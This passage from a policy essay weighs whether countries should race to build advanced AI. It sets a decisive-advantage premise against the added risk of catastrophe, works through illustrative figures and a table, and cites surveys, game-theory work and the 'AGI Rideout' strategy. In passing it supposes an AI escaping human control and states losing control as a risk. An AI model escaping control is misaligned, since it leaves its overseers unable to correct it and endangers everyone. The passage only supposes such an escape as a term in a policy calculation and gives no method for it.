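- V is the loss if the rival gets it;
- r is the added risk of catastrophe from racing;
- C is the cost of that catastrophe.

Suppose the premise has a 20 percent chance of being true (p = 0.2), racing raises a country's chance of being first from 70 to 85 percent (d = 0.15), and the country considers a rival's victory exactly as bad as a catastrophe. The left side is then 3 percent of that loss (0.2 × 0.15), so racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of catastrophe by less than 3 percentage points. These numbers and the variations in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

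| Assumption changed | Most added risk that racing could justify |
|---|---|
| None | 3 points |
| The premise is certainly true (p = 1) | 15 points |
| The premise has a 5 percent chance of being true (p = 0.05) | 0.75 points |
| The rival responds by racing, so d falls to 0.02 | 0.4 points |
| A catastrophe is five times as bad as a rival's victory | 0.6 points |

The row about the rival's response is especially important because racing changes who wins only if it widens the gap between the two sides. If the rival also speeds up, or steals the faster project's discoveries, both countries take more risk and their chances of winning hardly change.

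The right side of the test is no easier to estimate. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing adds 15 points of risk, which would cancel the whole benefit even if the premise were certainly true. They base the figure on surveys in which roughly 40 to 50 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. But the surveys concern advanced AI in general and don't measure how much of the danger would disappear if countries developed it more slowly, so 15 points may well be too high for r.

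Raising p without raising r would also be a mistake. If the premise is true, AI is probably improving very fast and is strong enough to defeat any army, which makes both an escape and its consequences worse. Suppose racing adds 10 points of risk if a decisive advantage is attainable and 1 point if it isn't. With p at 0.2, r is 2.8 points, and racing barely passes the test. If racing adds 15 points in the first case, r is 3.8 points and racing fails. Raising p wouldn't change that result, because the added risk cancels the benefit if the advantage is attainable, and racing only adds risk if it isn't.

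A small probability is enough only if racing is worth its dangers when the premise is true and does almost no harm when it is false. With the figures of 10 points and 1 point, p has to be above about 17 percent. If racing did no harm when the premise was false, any probability above zero would be enough. Ordinary benefits such as markets and conventional strength could make up for some of the harm, which would lower the probability required. Anyone who relies on a small chance of foreign domination must also count small chances of losing control, since both terms in the test multiply a probability by a very large loss.

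The test compares racing with not racing, but a government that doesn't race can still negotiate, protect its laboratories from theft and keep its nuclear forces hard to destroy. Each of these makes a rival less likely to gain a decisive advantage, which leaves less risk for racing to prevent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding the cumulative dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a game between states could create conditions for cooperation.

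Frelinger and Mueller design their "AGI Rideout" strategy for this uncertainty. They want a more resilient AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that the United States keeps as many options as possible whatever course AGI takes. If the premise is false, little is wasted, because resilient data centres and good defences are useful anyway. If the premise is true, the strategy's value depends on whether these preparations work against a superintelligence. A government that waits for proof before doing more might then have only a few months left to act.
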